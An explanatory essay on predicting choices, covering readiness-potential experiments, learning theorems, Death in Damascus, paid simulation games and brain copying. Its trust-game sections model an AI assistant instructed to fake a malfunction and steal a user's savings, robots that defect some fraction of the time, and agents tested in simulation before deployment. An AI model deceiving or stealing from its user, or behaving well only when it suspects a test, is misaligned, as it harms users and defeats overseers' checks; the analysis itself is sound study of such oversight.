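A guessing machine predicts only from past moves. A predictor that measures brain activity might also detect the next move while the player is preparing it. Before a voluntary movement, activity in the motor areas of the brain slowly builds up. Neuroscientists call this build-up the readiness potential, and it shows in an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording from electrodes on the scalp.

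In *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements* (2015), Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues used the readiness potential to set up a game between a person and a computer. As *Free Will and Neuroscience* describes it, a green light came on, and after about two seconds the player could press a floor button with one foot whenever they liked. They earned points if they pressed it before a red light came on. In the first stage, the red light came on at random times, and the researchers used the EEG recordings to train a program to detect the readiness potential. In the second, the computer turned on the red light when it detected that the player was about to move. In the third, the researchers told players to try to move unpredictably.

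Players could still cancel a movement after the readiness potential had begun if the red light came on more than about 200 milliseconds before the movement would have started. If it came on later, they moved anyway. The researchers call this cutoff the point of no return.

The red light in effect shows the player a forecast, and a player who sees it in time can make the forecast false by keeping still. After the point of no return the player can't stop, but by then the computer has only a fifth of a second to use its forecast. A player who cancels the movement doesn't win, though, because they also miss the chance to score.

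One of the researchers, John-Dylan Haynes, said in Neuroscience News' *Do We Have Free Will?* that people's freedom "is much less limited than previously thought". The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that an early brain signal doesn't commit a person to moving. There are several reasons not to read more into it:

- Schultze-Kraft and colleagues count any accuracy above chance as prediction. In matching pennies, that could mean a loss of almost nothing per round or of the whole stake.
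- The program detected whether and when a player would move. A predictor in matching pennies has to know which side the player will choose.
- The point of no return probably varies from one movement to the next, and *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* warns that it may be impossible to tell in a single case whether it has passed. It advises against using such signals to trigger critical actions.
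- Pressing a button at an arbitrary moment has no real consequences. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* cites experiments suggesting that the readiness potential is absent when people make more deliberate choices.

Nobody has settled why there is a point of no return. *Simulating the point of no return in human volitional action* (2025), a conference poster about a computer model of the cortex, suggests that practising an action creates circuits whose activity reinforces itself and can't be stopped once it passes a certain level.

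Brain signals can also reveal which option a person will choose. In another experiment, epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for clinical reasons played a form of matching pennies. After a five-second countdown, they raised their left or right hand and won money if their opponent raised the other hand. Before the cue to go, low-frequency signals from ten electrodes predicted which hand they would raise.

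That is enough to beat a patient who decides during the countdown. But if the patient tosses a coin at the last moment and raises whichever hand it indicates, nothing in the brain beforehand could reveal the result. The electrodes could show at most that the patient intends to follow the coin.

### Two rational players who learn from each other's moves

A machine built from a few dozen relays can beat people who play matching pennies from habit. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, prove that in some games between two perfectly rational players, at least one never learns to predict the other.

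To forecast well by Foster and Young's standard, a player only has to estimate the probability that the other will play heads, and doesn't have to predict which side will come up. With a stake of one dollar this is easy, because both players know that the only equilibrium is for each to play heads half the time. Foster and Young then replace the dollar with treats. If both pennies show heads, player B buys player A an ice cream cone, and if both show tails, she buys him a milk shake. If the pennies differ, A buys B a coke or a bag of chips. A and B play once a day, and neither knows how much the other likes each treat.

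Suppose for simplicity that they care only about today's game, and that B has recently been alternating between heads and tails.

1. A expects tails from B today. He wants a match, so he plays tails for certain.
2. If B is also a good predictor, she foresees this and plays heads. A's forecast was wrong.
3. The same problem arises whenever both play a side for certain, since one of them wants to match and the other doesn't. So if both forecasts are good, at least one player must be randomising.
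4. A rational player randomises only if both sides are worth exactly the same to her. If B thinks A will play heads with probability r, this means

$$r\,u(\text{buy cone}) + (1-r)\,u(\text{eat chips}) = r\,u(\text{drink coke}) + (1-r)\,u(\text{buy shake})$$

5. After any given number of days, B could have arrived at only finitely many values of r. Her tastes could lie anywhere in a continuous range, so the probability that they satisfy the equation exactly is zero. The same goes for A.

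So both players choose a side with certainty, and at least one of them has made a bad forecast. The full theorem also covers players who plan ahead, but its proof is much longer. It assumes a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium uses all the available actions. A small random amount, fixed before play begins, is then added to each payoff. Each player knows only their own payoffs and learns about the other only by watching their actions. The game repeats forever, and both players give later rounds less weight. If the random amounts are small enough, then with probability one some player never learns to predict the other, and play never comes close to equilibrium.

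"Learning to predict" has an exact meaning here. Write f_t for a player's forecast of the probability of heads in round t, and q_t for the probability with which the opponent actually plays it. The player learns to predict if the average squared error shrinks to zero:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(f_t-q_t)^2 \to 0$$

A player can therefore learn to predict and still make occasional bad forecasts. Under the theorem, at least one player's bad forecasts never become rare enough to count as learning to predict.

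Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had earlier shown, apparently contradicting this, that rational players learn to predict each other if each initially gives some probability, however small, to the strategy the other is really using. But John Nachbar pointed out that this condition is hard to meet. Suppose each player believes that the other tosses the same biased coin every day. Each then responds rationally by playing heads for certain on some days and tails for certain on others, so neither is doing what the other believes.

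In matching pennies, if each player responds only to how often the other has played heads so far, the long-run frequencies approach the equilibrium. An onlooker counting heads and tails would see roughly the right proportions, and might not notice that the players were still misjudging each other from day to day.

This theorem doesn't rule out predicting a chooser by simulation, because a simulator has more to go on than her past actions. Nor does it rule out a program predicting someone whose habit it has found. Even in the cases the theorem covers, one of the two players might be predicting the other well. A player who fails to predict also need not lose much. Foster and Young's proof uses the fact that either player can secure an average payoff close to zero by playing heads at random half the time.

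### Whether to pay for a coin

Foster and Young's players randomise only when they are exactly indifferent, so they would never pay for a coin to flip. In *Dicing with Death* (2014), Ahmed argues that a chooser facing a good predictor should sometimes pay for one, and that causal decision theory is wrong because it implies that she shouldn't.

*On Dicing with Death* (Lu, 2018) sets out the argument with a case in which Death tells the chooser that he has an appointment with her tomorrow, in either Aleppo or Damascus. Death is an excellent predictor and has already written down the city where he expects her to be. If they meet, she dies. A merchant offers, for a small fee, to toss a coin to decide where she goes, and Death can't foresee the result. Apart from the fee, this is matching pennies with payoffs of 10 for survival and 0 for death.

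Let x be her probability that Death is in Aleppo, and d the fee. On the causal score,

$$U(\text{Aleppo}) = 10(1-x), \qquad U(\text{Damascus}) = 10x, \qquad U(\text{coin}) = 5-d$$

The expected values of going to the two cities add up to 10, so one of them is always at least 5. Whatever she believes about where Death is, she would therefore rather go straight to one of the cities than pay for the coin. If Death is right with probability p, an evidential reasoner values either city at 10(1 − p) and pays for the coin if its price, d, is less than 10p − 5. If p is 0.99, she would pay up to 4.90, nearly half the value she places on her life.

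Defenders of causal decision theory reply that her own deliberation can serve as a coin. If she starts to favour Aleppo, she has reason to think Death is there, which makes Damascus look better, and vice versa. Her deliberation settles only when she is equally inclined towards both. Something then has to break the tie, and from her point of view it might as well be a coin toss. If Death can't foresee how the tie will break, she gets an even chance of survival for free. Lu adds that she could also toss a penny herself.

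Schwarz's *Dicing with death* examines what happens if Death can foresee how the coin lands, how the tie is broken, both, or neither. The payoffs are averages.

| What Death can foresee | Causal reasoner | Evidential reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 5 − d |
| The coin only | 5 | 0, if she goes straight to a city |
| The tie-break only | 0, if she stays undecided | 5 − d |
| Both | 0, if she stays undecided | 0 |

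Ahmed's argument depends on the third row. Schwarz doubts that causal decision theory tells her to stay undecided there. If she knows that Death can foresee the tie-break, she can be certain of dying while she is undecided, so each of the three options looks better than staying undecided. But none of them is stable either. If she is sure she will go to Aleppo, she would rather go to Damascus. If she is sure she will use the coin, she thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, and would rather go straight to one and avoid the fee. To make this step seem less perverse, Schwarz supposes that the fee is her arms. Once she is confident that she will toss the coin, she could have the same chance of survival and keep her arms by going straight to Aleppo.

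So causal decision theory may not recommend any option in this case. Schwarz finds that awkward but tolerable, and notes that tossing the coin ranks highest if we rank the unstable options by how good each looks to the chooser while she is set on it.

Lu's other objection is that the story doesn't explain how Death could foresee the tie-break but not the coin. Statistics about her past wouldn't be enough, because she has never been in this situation before. Simulating her deliberation would take Death only as far as the even split, since even she can't tell which way she will go from there. This last argument is weak, because a process can seem random to the person it happens in and still be deterministic. A predictor who copied her whole brain would copy whatever breaks the tie, and so would foresee her choice but not the merchant's toss, as Ahmed's story requires.

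Lu also compares two penalty kicks. In both, the goalkeeper saves 99 per cent of shots, and the kicker has a gadget that randomises the direction of the shot but leaves a small scar. In the first, the goalkeeper watches the kicker's muscles until the last moment. Everyone agrees that the kicker should use the gadget, because it removes the information the goalkeeper relies on. In the second, when the kicker steps onto the pitch, the goalkeeper decides which way to dive and then closes his eyes. Lu says the gadget is useless in this case, and that Death is like this goalkeeper.

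An evidential theorist can answer that, against the second goalkeeper, kickers who use the gadget still score half the time, while the others score once in a hundred. Lu accepts that causal reasoners do badly against Death if the story is coherent and they can't randomise for free, but he blames the situation, not the theory. The same disagreement came up over Newcomb's problem, and letting the chooser randomise doesn't settle it.

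Solomon, in *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, suggests that risk aversion might make some similar cases less troubling for causal decision theory, but concedes that Ahmed's example shows it can't be a complete answer. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, propose functional decision theory, the close relative of UDT that Schwarz criticised. If Death's forecast depends on the agent's decision procedure, Death would be in whichever city the procedure selects, Aleppo or Damascus, so the agent pays for the coin.

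If the merchant had come before Death made his prediction, a causal reasoner with no free coin would also have paid up to 4.90. For the same reason, she would bind herself to one-boxing before Newcomb's predictor examined her.

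## Games in which a player can pay to simulate the other

In the games so far, a predictor who could look at the chooser's decision could do so for free. Kovařík and colleagues instead take an ordinary two-player game and let one player, the predictor, pay a cost c to learn which action the other will take, including the result of any coin tosses, and play a best response to it. A predictor who doesn't pay knows only what he can work out from the payoffs. The chooser never learns whether the predictor paid.

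The model assumes that a predictor who has simulated the other player always plays a best response, so he can't threaten to refuse an unfair split, as the agent in the division game might.

### What a look is worth

Suppose the chooser plays each action b with probability σ(b), and u(a, b) is the predictor's payoff when he plays a. The value of information of simulation is

$$\text{VoI}(\sigma)=\sum_b \sigma(b)\,\max_a u(a,b)\;-\;\max_a \sum_b \sigma(b)\,u(a,b)$$

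The first term is his average if he sees each action before he responds. The second is his average if he knows only her odds and picks the best single response to them. In the orchard, Sam's perfect forecast was worth 2.40 a night by this measure. (That is the author's own arithmetic, like every figure below without a named source.)

The player who can simulate should always pay to do so if the simulation is worth more than its cost, c, and never if it is worth less. So if he pays only some of the time, the simulation must be worth c, and we can usually work out from this how often the chooser misbehaves.

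### A trust game

In Kovařík and colleagues' main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and is thinking of letting an AI assistant from the company Bobble manage them. If the assistant is honest, it makes a $50,000 profit, which she and Bobble split. But Bobble might have told it to fake a malfunction and steal all $150,000. The table gives payoffs in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

| | Bobble cooperates | Bobble defects |
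|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Alice trusts Bobble, Bobble does better by defecting, so she walks out and both get nothing. Bobble then shares some of the assistant's code, and Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run it in a sandbox and see what the assistant will do.

She won't do this every time. If she did, Bobble would always cooperate, and she could save the fee by trusting it blindly. But if she always trusted it blindly, it would always defect. The equilibrium lies in between:

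1. Let d be the probability that Bobble defects. If Alice trusts it blindly, she averages 25(1 − d) − 100d. If she simulates, she trusts only an honest assistant and averages 25(1 − d) − 7.
2. These are equal when 100d = 7, so Bobble defects 7 per cent of the time.
3. Let s be the probability that Alice simulates, and suppose she otherwise trusts blindly. Bobble gets 25 by cooperating, whether or not she simulates. By defecting it averages 150(1 − s), because it gets away with the money only if she didn't look.
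4. These are equal when 1 − s is one sixth, so Alice simulates five times in six.
5. Alice averages 25 × 0.93 − 7 = 16.25, and Bobble averages 25.

Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000 compared with when she walked out. Alice, the predictor, benefits from her forecast but ends up with less than Bobble because she pays the fee and Bobble occasionally steals from her. Bobble still can't guarantee itself more than zero, since Alice can walk out.

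The option to simulate also doesn't guarantee that they reach this outcome. If Alice expects Bobble to defect at least 72 per cent of the time, the simulation isn't worth $7,000 to her, and she walks out as before.

### Why a cheaper look need not be a more frequent one

One might expect Alice to simulate more often if the programmer charged less. She doesn't.

| Cost of a look | Bobble defects | Alice simulates | Alice's average | Bobble's average |
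|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15% | 5 times in 6 | 6.25 | 25 |
| 7 | 7% | 5 times in 6 | 16.25 | 25 |
| 1 | 1% | 5 times in 6 | 23.75 | 25 |

Alice's rate of simulation has to leave Bobble indifferent between honesty and theft. Bobble doesn't pay the fee, so the fee doesn't affect this rate. The fee does affect how often Bobble steals, because that rate has to leave Alice indifferent about paying it. Alice would simulate more often if theft became more tempting. If it paid Bobble 250, for example, she would simulate nine times in ten.

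Kovařík and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. As the cost of simulation changes, the predictor's strategy can stay the same while the chooser's changes linearly, except at a finite number of costs where the equilibrium may change abruptly. In the trust game, one of these costs is 20. Above it, simulating Bobble is never worth the cost, whatever Bobble does.

If somebody paid Alice to look, she would always look, and Bobble would always cooperate. In their later paper, Kovařík and colleagues doubt that this would work in practice, because Alice could keep the subsidy and put less effort into the analysis.

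### A power that costs its owner

In the next game, which Kovařík and colleagues call the commitment game, the option to simulate can hurt the player who has it. The predictor's payoff is listed first.

| | Chooser plays left | Chooser plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor plays up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Predictor plays down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Left gives the chooser a higher payoff than right whatever the predictor does, so without simulation she plays left. He responds with down, and they get 2 and 1.

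Now suppose she is sure that he will look. If she plays left, he will play down and she will get 1. If she plays right, he will play up and she will get 2. So she plays right, and the outcome moves from (2, 1) to (1, 2). Being able to simulate her has halved his payoff, even if simulation costs nothing.

The omniscient driver in Chicken could not avoid foreseeing the other driver's move, but this predictor can choose not to look. If the chooser is certain to play left, the predictor would learn nothing by looking, so he has no reason to pay for it. If he isn't going to look, she has no reason to play anything but left. The old outcome therefore remains an equilibrium at any price of zero or more. In the division game a promise not to look was hard to believe, but here even a small fee makes it believable, as long as he is sure what she will do.

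But the fee doesn't remove the new equilibrium. If simulating her costs 0.10, there is an equilibrium in which he simulates her half the time and otherwise plays up, while she plays left one time in twenty. He averages 0.95 and she averages 2. If simulation is free, the old equilibrium also becomes fragile, because even the slightest chance that she will play right by mistake gives him a reason to simulate her. If somebody pays him to simulate her, the old equilibrium disappears.

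### Who gains from simulation

In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, simulation can help only the predictor. Suppose the chooser picks a whole number from 1 to 10, the predictor tries to name it, and the loser pays the winner 1. Without simulation, the predictor is right one time in ten and averages −0.80. Simulating the chooser guarantees him a win, which raises his average by 1.80 before the cost of simulation. If simulation costs 0.50, he simulates every round and nets 0.50, while the chooser loses 1 each time, however she randomises. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in every zero-sum game, at every price of simulation, the predictor does at least as well as in the equilibrium without simulation, and the chooser does no better.

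Simulation can help both players when they fail to cooperate only because the predictor doesn't trust the chooser. More precisely, suppose that if the chooser could commit to an action, both players would do better than in any equilibrium of the original game. Then, except in some games with tied payoffs, if simulation costs little enough, it creates an equilibrium that both prefer to all the original ones.

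The option to simulate can also harm both players. In another of their examples, the predictor invites the chooser to join him in a start-up that will earn them 100 each. She will keep her share in an account with a four-letter password. If he guesses the password, he ends up with 200 and she with −10. If he guesses wrong, he goes to jail. With 456,976 possible passwords, he wouldn't dare guess, so she can safely accept. But if he can cheaply simulate her choosing the password, he will steal the money. She foresees this and turns him down, so neither earns the 100.

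The table compares these games, taking a refusal in the last one to be worth 0 to both.

| Game and cost of a look | Predictor, without and with simulation | Chooser, without and with simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game, 7 | 0, then 16.25 | 0, then 25 |
| Commitment game, 0.10 (new equilibrium) | 2, then 0.95 | 1, then 2 |
| Guessing a number, 0.50 | −0.80, then 0.50 | 0.80, then −1 |
| Start-up with a password, very low | 100, then about 0 | 100, then 0 |

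In some games, cooperation requires an intermediate price for simulation. Suppose an arrangement is unfair to the predictor if he never simulates the chooser and unfair to the chooser if he always does. If either player can opt out, they will cooperate only when simulation is neither free nor too expensive. Kovařík and colleagues show that there is, in general, no known fast way to determine whether simulation creates an equilibrium at least as good for both players as every equilibrium of the original game.

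### When the predictor learns only the odds

In their later paper, Kovařík and colleagues let the predictor buy only the chooser's odds, and not the result of her coin toss. Their trust game has slightly different payoffs: 20 each for honest dealing, and −100 for Alice and 100 for Bob if he betrays her. Bob sends a robot to act for him, and Alice can inspect it for 2. This inspection turns out to be useless:

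1. Suppose Bob plans to send a robot that always cooperates. If Alice inspects it, she will trust it.
2. She would also trust a robot that cooperates 99 per cent of the time, and Bob would earn more from that one.
3. Once she has paid for the inspection, she can't get the 2 back. She will trust any robot that cooperates at least five times in six, the rate at which trusting breaks even. So Bob has no reason to send a better one.
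4. At that rate she never recovers her 2, so she doesn't inspect.
5. If she doesn't inspect, Bob does best to send a robot that always defects, and she walks out.

Lowering the price doesn't help, because Bob leaves her nothing to pay it with. Kovařík and colleagues prove more generally that paying to learn the odds of the chooser's moves can't create an equilibrium that is better for both players if the chooser sees the predictor's move before acting. This holds at least when the chooser never picks a response if another would be better for both players.

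Alice does better if she can trust Bob partially. Suppose she can choose safer terms, which pay each of them 10 if the robot cooperates, and pay Alice −25 and Bob 25 if it defects. After an inspection, she prefers full trust only if the robot cooperates at least 75 times in 85, or about 88.2 per cent of the time. Below that she switches to the safer terms, which greatly lowers Bob's payoff, so he has a reason to keep the robot's rate of cooperation from falling below that threshold.

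When the inspection fee is 2, Bob sends a robot that cooperates with probability 88.2 per cent in 92 per cent of games, and one that always defects in the rest. Alice inspects the robot in nine games out of 29 and otherwise chooses the safer terms without looking. She averages about 3.41 and Bob about 17.24, so both gain, even though his robots would defect almost one time in five.

The start-up also becomes possible again, because learning the odds of a random password doesn't help anyone guess it. The two players are better off with the weaker predictor.

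Alice could estimate a robot's odds of cooperating by running it many times. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) considers choices by an agent that can't remember whether it has faced the same decision before. In one example, a simulator tests an agent several times in a row and deploys it only if it behaves every time. An agent that misbehaves with some fixed probability becomes exponentially less likely to pass as the number of tests grows. A robot that cooperates five times in six would pass ten tests only about 16 per cent of the time. But in the plain trust game, Alice already knew the odds and would still have accepted a bad robot, so testing helps her only if she can bind herself to reject any robot that fails.

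### Two players who simulate each other

If both players simulate each other, neither ever acts, because each simulation starts another. Scriven's chooser and her predictor faced the same regress. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described one way around it, in which each player submits a program to play for them and each program receives the other's code. In a program equilibrium, neither player could gain by submitting a different program.

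The program CliqueBot cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. In a typical Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. If both players submit CliqueBot, both get 3, and a player who switched to another program would get at most 1.

This is very fragile, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024). If two people write slightly different versions of CliqueBot, the programs will defect on each other. A more tolerant program cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate. Two such programs do cooperate, even though each one's decision seems to depend on the other's. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) verifies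 results of this kind with a computer proof checker. But it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a program as opaque as a large neural network.

Simulation requires only that the other program will run. Caspar Oesterheld's 2019 solution to the regress was to give each program a small chance of stopping at every level:

```
def fairbot(opponent):
    if random() < 0.01:
        return "cooperate"
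    return opponent(fairbot)
```

When two of these programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one of the copies draws a number below 0.01 and cooperates. The copy simulating it then cooperates too, and so on back up to the real players. The chain ends with probability one, after 99 simulations on average. A program that always defects against `fairbot` averages only 1.04, because `fairbot` cooperates with it just one time in a hundred.

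### What simulating programs can achieve

Tennenholtz proved that programs that compare code can sustain any payoffs the players could reach by randomising independently, as long as each player gets at least the minimum the others could hold them to. With two players, this minimum equals the payoff each can guarantee themselves. Cooper and colleagues ask how much of this range programs can sustain if they only simulate.

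Oesterheld's method breaks down with three players if each program simulates both of the others. If each copy has a 1 per cent chance of stopping, it starts nearly two more on average, and the process has only about a 1 per cent chance of ever ending. Cooper and colleagues avoid this by having each program first draw the number of levels it will run, then control the random numbers it passes to its copies so that they run fewer levels. Each level then resembles a round of a repeated game, and a program can respond to everything that happened in earlier rounds.

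If the programs share a source of random numbers, they can sustain any payoffs that the players could reach by coordinating their actions, provided each player gets strictly more than that minimum. Without shared random numbers they can't always do so, because a player's simulated action may differ from the real one. If a player defects one time in ten, the others may see a defection in only one simulation in ten, and not necessarily when the player really defects. This doesn't matter in games where each player's action adds a separate amount to everyone's payoff, and Cooper and colleagues show that in such games the programs can sustain nearly all the same payoffs even without shared random numbers.

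Shared random numbers do matter in Cooper and colleagues' example of three pirates with 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, they get 10 each. If the first pirate defects, he gets 14, unless both of the others have hired a lawyer, in which case everyone gets 9. Both must therefore catch him on the same occasion. A program can also simulate only copies that run fewer levels of simulation than it does, so a pirate can submit a program that defects only when it is running many levels. To police each other, each pirate would have to run more levels than the others, which is impossible. Cooper and colleagues prove that programs relying on simulation alone cannot sustain the even split without shared random numbers.

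A program that can't predict a coin toss can partly compensate by simulating more than once. In another of their examples, player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2. Sending doubles it to $6, and player 2 can keep everything or return $4. Suppose player 1's program simulates player 2's program once and sends the money if the simulation returns $4. Player 2 can then gain by keeping everything a quarter of the time, which earns $2.25 on average instead of the $2 from always returning $4. If player 1's program runs two independent simulations and sends the money only if both return $4, keeping everything a quarter of the time earns player 2 only about $1.69 on average, and no other rate earns more than $2. Alice couldn't deter Bob this way because she decided whether to trust him after seeing his odds, whereas the rule in player 1's program is fixed beforehand.

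In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) consider two AI agents who together watch a simulation of their own encounter before they act. One level of simulation doesn't produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because agents who have watched a simulation know they are real, so they defect. But suppose the simulated agents also watch a simulation, and so on, with a 1 per cent chance at each level that no further simulation is run. An agent who has just watched a simulation then can't tell whether she is in one herself. She gains from defecting only if she is real, and she probably isn't, so mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium.

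Kovarik and colleagues show that when the players can simulate each other, the game is equivalent to one repeated indefinitely, where threats can support unfair outcomes as well as fair ones. For example, one agent could make the other accept being cheated whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten. Simulation therefore makes more outcomes possible but doesn't determine which one the players reach.

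### When the chooser is a person

Nobody can submit a person's source code, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that programs can be fully transparent to one another in a way humans can't. Duclaux and colleagues model partial transparency by giving each program only a belief about which program it faces. If this belief reveals nothing, the game is the same as the original. In their experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, greater transparency made more cooperation possible. Two strangers are probably not very transparent to each other, though people can become more so through contracts or published rules specifying what each side will do if the other keeps its word.

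Testing a person is also harder than testing a program. The person must not be able to tell the test from the real game, and repeated tests work properly only if she forgets the earlier ones, which would require something like Schwarz's memory pill. If she is willing to toss a coin at the last moment, the later model fits her better, because its predictor learns only the odds instead of foreseeing everything.

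Dealings between people can also involve a fee for information and uncertainty about whether anyone has paid it. A lender can order a credit check and an employer can call a former boss, and the borrower or applicant often doesn't know whether they have. The reasoning about the value of information applies to these checks too, because it doesn't depend on the information coming from a simulation, though the checks can be wrong.

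Suppose Alice is dealing with a human manager in the original trust game, and for $7,000 she can buy a report on him that is right with probability p, whether he is honest or not. He can't influence the report except by being honest. If she always buys it and follows it, he averages 25p by being honest and 150(1 − p) by stealing. Honesty pays only when

$$25p > 150(1-p), \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \tfrac{6}{7} \approx 0.857$$

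With a less accurate report, he steals even if she checks every time, so she walks out. If the report is right 90 per cent of the time, there is an equilibrium in which he steals about 10 per cent of the time and she buys the report about 94 per cent of the time, compared with 7 and 83 per cent for a perfect simulation. She averages about $12,200 and he averages about $22,600. She buys the less reliable report more often because he might steal and still pass the check, so it takes a higher chance of being checked to deter him.

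## Copying one particular brain

A perfect simulator of a particular person needs the state of her brain, the laws by which that state changes, the inputs she will receive before she chooses, and enough speed to predict her choice before she makes it. People who describe Newcomb's problem usually assume all of this in a sentence. Nobody can yet meet these requirements for a human being, and it isn't clear that anyone could measure the brain's state accurately enough even with perfect instruments.

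### Reading the state

Researchers map a brain's wiring by fixing the tissue chemically, cutting it into slices tens of nanometres thick and imaging each slice with an electron microscope. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) explains that this process destroys the brain and happens after death, so the map comes too late to predict the person's decisions. Scanners that work on living people, such as fMRI, can't pick out single neurons.

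These are limits of present technology. Aaronson thinks computing power is the lesser problem. He asks whether any technology that physics allows could read everything relevant to her behaviour without harming her. He argues that if something rules this out in principle, it is probably the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics. According to this theorem, no physical process can make an exact copy of a system in an unknown quantum state while preserving the original.

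The proof is short. A quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a mixture of 0 and 1, written α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where α and β determine the odds of reading 0 or 1. Suppose a machine copies 0 to 00 and 1 to 11. Quantum processes are linear, which means that they act on each part of a mixture separately, so the machine must do this:

$$\alpha|0\rangle+\beta|1\rangle \;\longrightarrow\; \alpha|00\rangle+\beta|11\rangle$$

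But two separate copies of the original would be

$$\alpha^2|00\rangle+\alpha\beta|01\rangle+\alpha\beta|10\rangle+\beta^2|11\rangle$$

The two expressions match only if α or β is zero, in which case the qubit was an ordinary bit. Measuring the qubit first doesn't help, because the measurement gives a single 0 or 1 and destroys the rest of the information.

This matters for prediction only if such tiny details can affect what she chooses. In Aaronson's example of how they might, an electron in her brain absorbs a photon, which shifts a few molecules near a channel in the wall of a neuron. The channel opens, the neuron fires, and other neurons fire in response. The process would also have to be fairly quick. Aaronson thinks ten seconds between the quantum event and the choice would be acceptable, but a year would not. He quotes the neuroscientist Christof Koch as saying that nobody knows how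 much of the randomness in neurons comes from magnified quantum events and how much from ordinary thermal motion.

If quantum randomness does decide some of her choices, a simulator can learn only her odds, as with a coin tossed after the copying. Aaronson is interested in a stronger possibility, that nobody could learn even the odds. This requires some of the quantum states that affect her to go back to the beginning of the universe without passing through anything a predictor could have measured. A photon from a laser wouldn't qualify, because the predictor could have examined the laser. Aaronson calls these states "freebits" and suggests that photons left over from the early universe might carry them. One objection he raises is that someone deep in a mine, shielded from this radiation, would apparently become predictable.

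He doesn't claim that any of this is true, and says he remains sceptical of it himself. He grants that it is legitimate to conjecture that perfect brain-copying is possible in principle. In his view, whether it is possible depends on whether the brain has a "clean digital abstraction layer", a set of larger-scale features that hold everything relevant to memory and thought, work like an ordinary digital computation, and are affected by quantum events at most as random noise. A scanner could copy such a layer without breaking any law of physics, but if the brain has no such layer, the scanner would either miss something that matters or disturb it.

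A chooser in matching pennies doesn't need freebits, because evenly balanced noise that arises after the copying is as good as a fair coin.

### How quickly a small error grows

A copy could also go wrong because the scan was slightly inaccurate. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Heninger and Johnson argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023) that this makes some human behaviour inherently unpredictable.

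Suppose the scan measures the brain's state with an error ε, as a fraction of the full range, and the error doubles every τ seconds. The forecast becomes useless at the time T when the error covers the full range:

$$\varepsilon\,2^{T/\tau}=1, \quad\text{so}\quad T=\tau\log_2\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

The logarithm is the number of bits of precision in the scan. Forecasting one interval further therefore requires one more bit, which halves the initial error again.

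AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) collects some measured rates. In a network of guinea pig neurons, the error doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds. In recordings of whole-brain activity during epileptic seizures, it doubled every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. The table assumes a scan accurate to nine significant digits, or about 30 bits. (These forecast times are the author's own arithmetic, like every figure below without a named source.)

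| System | Error doubles every | Forecast from 30 bits | Bits needed for 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guinea pig neurons | 10 milliseconds | 0.3 seconds | 1,000 |
| Brain during a seizure | 0.4 seconds | 12 seconds | 25 |

A scanner a thousand times more precise would add 10 bits, which would extend the prediction by a tenth of a second in the first case and four seconds in the second.

Neither rate necessarily applies to a healthy person making a decision. Researchers disagree about whether normal brain recordings show chaos or only noise. AI Impacts found that chaotic and non-chaotic behaviour both seem possible at every scale, from molecules to whole brains, and that it is hard to show that errors are amplified at every step from atoms to actions. If some scale in between isn't chaotic, errors from smaller scales average out there and the predictor can ignore them.

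AI Impacts concludes that nobody could completely predict the dynamics of a human brain. This is probably right, but a predictor usually needs to predict only one choice. Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its exact course isn't, though in some systems the statistics also change chaotically.

### Why a rough copy might be enough

Brains have to work despite noise. Their molecules are always moving, and a person whose plans changed with every molecular jolt couldn't carry them out. Aaronson similarly argues that a brain as chaotic as the weather couldn't support rational thought. He expects most molecular changes to leave the pattern of neural firing unchanged, but a few to alter it drastically by pushing a critical neuron over its threshold.

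Some nervous tissue is extremely reliable. Nautilus' *Your Brain Is On the Brink of Chaos* (2014) gives the example of a heart's 40,000 control neurons, which can keep it beating for a decade or more after a transplant without outside control. Controlling a heartbeat is different from making a decision, but AI Impacts describes something similar in the part of a rabbit's brain that processes smells. Activity there is normally chaotic, but when the rabbit encounters a smell it has learned, the activity settles into a regular pattern specific to that smell. How easy the same neurons are to predict can therefore change from moment to moment.

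RIKEN's *Chaotic dynamics in the brain may enable probabilistic thinking* (2024) reports a computer analysis suggesting that brains may use chaos to estimate probabilities. Evolution may therefore not have removed chaos wherever it could.

People also often have more reasons for a decision than they need. Someone who is allergic to nuts, dislikes the taste and isn't hungry will refuse a slice of walnut cake, and a copy of her will refuse it too, even if it is wrong about whether she is hungry.

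A predictor may not need a copy of the brain. Aaronson cites an experiment in which researchers used brain scans to predict which of two buttons a person would press, at least four seconds in advance and with about 60 per cent accuracy. He once wrote a crude program that predicted a person's next key press from the earlier ones alone, and it was right about 70 per cent of the time. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the researchers had spaced out the presses to remove the patterns that such a program exploits. But both methods did better than chance without anything close to a model of every neuron.

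### What researchers have reproduced so far

Even a perfect wiring map wouldn't show how the brain changes from moment to moment. It would show which neurons connect and at how many points, but not how strong the signals between them are or how learning alters those signals.

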